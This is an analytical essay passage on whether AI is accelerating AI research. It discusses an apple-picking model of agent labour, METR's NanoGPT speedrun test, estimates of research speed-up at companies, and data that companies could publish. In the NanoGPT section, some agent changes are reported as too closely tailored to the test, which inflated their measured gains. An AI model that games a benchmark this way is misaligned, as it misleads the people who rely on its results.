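Agents that work on their own raise a further difficulty. Standard growth models treat AI labour as additional researchers, so twice as many agents amount to twice as many researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that current agents are more like robots that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. They pick those cheaply, but people have to pick the rest. The share of apples left is

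h · e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1−h) · e^(−p·x)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents find apples.

For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them four times as fast per dollar as people do. The table uses p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 per $1,000.

| Budget | Picked by people alone | Picked by agents alone |
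|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 13% |
| $3,700 | 31% | 31% |
| $7,400 | 52% | 38% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

With $3,700, an agent achieves as much as a person. Doubling the budget adds 21 percentage points for people but only 7 for agents, so two agents are worth much less than two people. The best plan is to spend about $1,700 on agents and the rest on people. The agents would then do work that would have cost about $2,200 if people had done it, saving only $500.

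In this model, each new generation of AI gives progress a one-time boost, and afterwards human effort yields the same proportional gains as before. Frequent releases can make a series of boosts look like steady acceleration. Progress could accelerate indefinitely without people only if each generation improved its successor by more than its predecessor had improved it. That depends on how many easy improvements remain, which Cunningham and Shetty don't estimate. They also leave out the help that AI gives to people.

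### The NanoGPT test

METR tested the apple-picking idea in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public training contest. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. In the table above, that horizon is $3,700.

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and started them from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The two best models made real but small improvements, about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the first gain and 50% of the second, because some changes were too closely tailored to the test.

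The expenditure horizon depends heavily on what people would charge for the same progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of human cost relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the rest. It omits much of the thinking behind the improvements: one contributor estimated spending about 500 extra hours thinking about and discussing ideas, compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for all the work in the contest's history. The human cost may therefore be higher than $2,500 per 1%, which would make the agents compare more favorably.

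Even so, the gains levelled off quickly, as the apple-picking model predicts. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the second loop, in which cheaper AI labour speeds up research, is currently weak.

The human results are more favourable to acceleration. METR found that the cost of each further 1% gain stayed roughly constant while training speed doubled, which implies a β near zero. If β were that low for AI research in general, returns to research would be far above 1 and the 15% threshold would fall. METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range, and contributors said good ideas were becoming harder to find.

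Newer models may find harder improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on the version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer. Opus 4.8 cut training to 3,018 steps, Opus 5 to 2,920 and Fable 5 to 2,726. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 170 steps after the first day and by 292 at the end. The ranking doesn't compare the models' costs with the cost of human work, so it can't be used to calculate an expenditure horizon.

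### Signs of acceleration at the companies

If AI has greatly increased research effort, progress should eventually speed up. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The labour correction accounts for a gap of about this size. If labour is a third of research cost, twofold to fourfold productivity gains give a loop strength of 0.09 to 0.19.

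Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic makes that claim look out of date for at least one company. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own capability index instead of the public ECI. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate or enter it directly into the condition.

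A rough conversion is still possible. The AI Futures Project attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. That requires research effort to rise 1.7-fold if λ is 1, or about 3.8-fold if λ is 0.4, which is close to Stockfish's value. Over 16 ECI points, those increases average about 3% and 8% per point. If the speed-up came within ten points, they would average 5% and 13%. All four figures are below 15%, but 13% is close enough that another modest error could change the result.

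In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition. But a company could double its pace while people still choose the research questions, and the pace could then stay at that level.

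According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, part of any acceleration comes from larger budgets and would end when the budgets stop growing.

Whitfill and Cunningham take a rapid acceleration more seriously than their 9% might suggest. They have looked at shortages of data, computing power and experiments as reasons it might fade, and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

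### The data companies could release

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish without revealing their methods. The most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. To calculate these, outsiders would need the computing power used to train models since 2024 and separate counts of researchers and engineers. Companies could also publish their total research spending with a price index for it, because chip prices fall relative to salaries.

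OpenAI has since released something close to the first item. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published how its models' pretraining perplexity has improved over time and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To work out algorithmic progress from it, outsiders would also need to know how much computing power each model used.

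To measure how effort responds to capability, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that compares better AI with worse AI, rather than AI with no AI. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare their progress. If teams with identical resources typically differ by a factor of 1.65, as in the earlier example, distinguishing a 9% response from a 15% one would take about 1,700 teams if the two models are one ECI point apart, or about 70 if they are five points apart.

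They also ask for evidence on how people, agents, and people working with agents perform on real training problems as spending rises. METR's NanoGPT study covers only people and agents working separately, although most researchers now work with AI. Where companies rely on surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.
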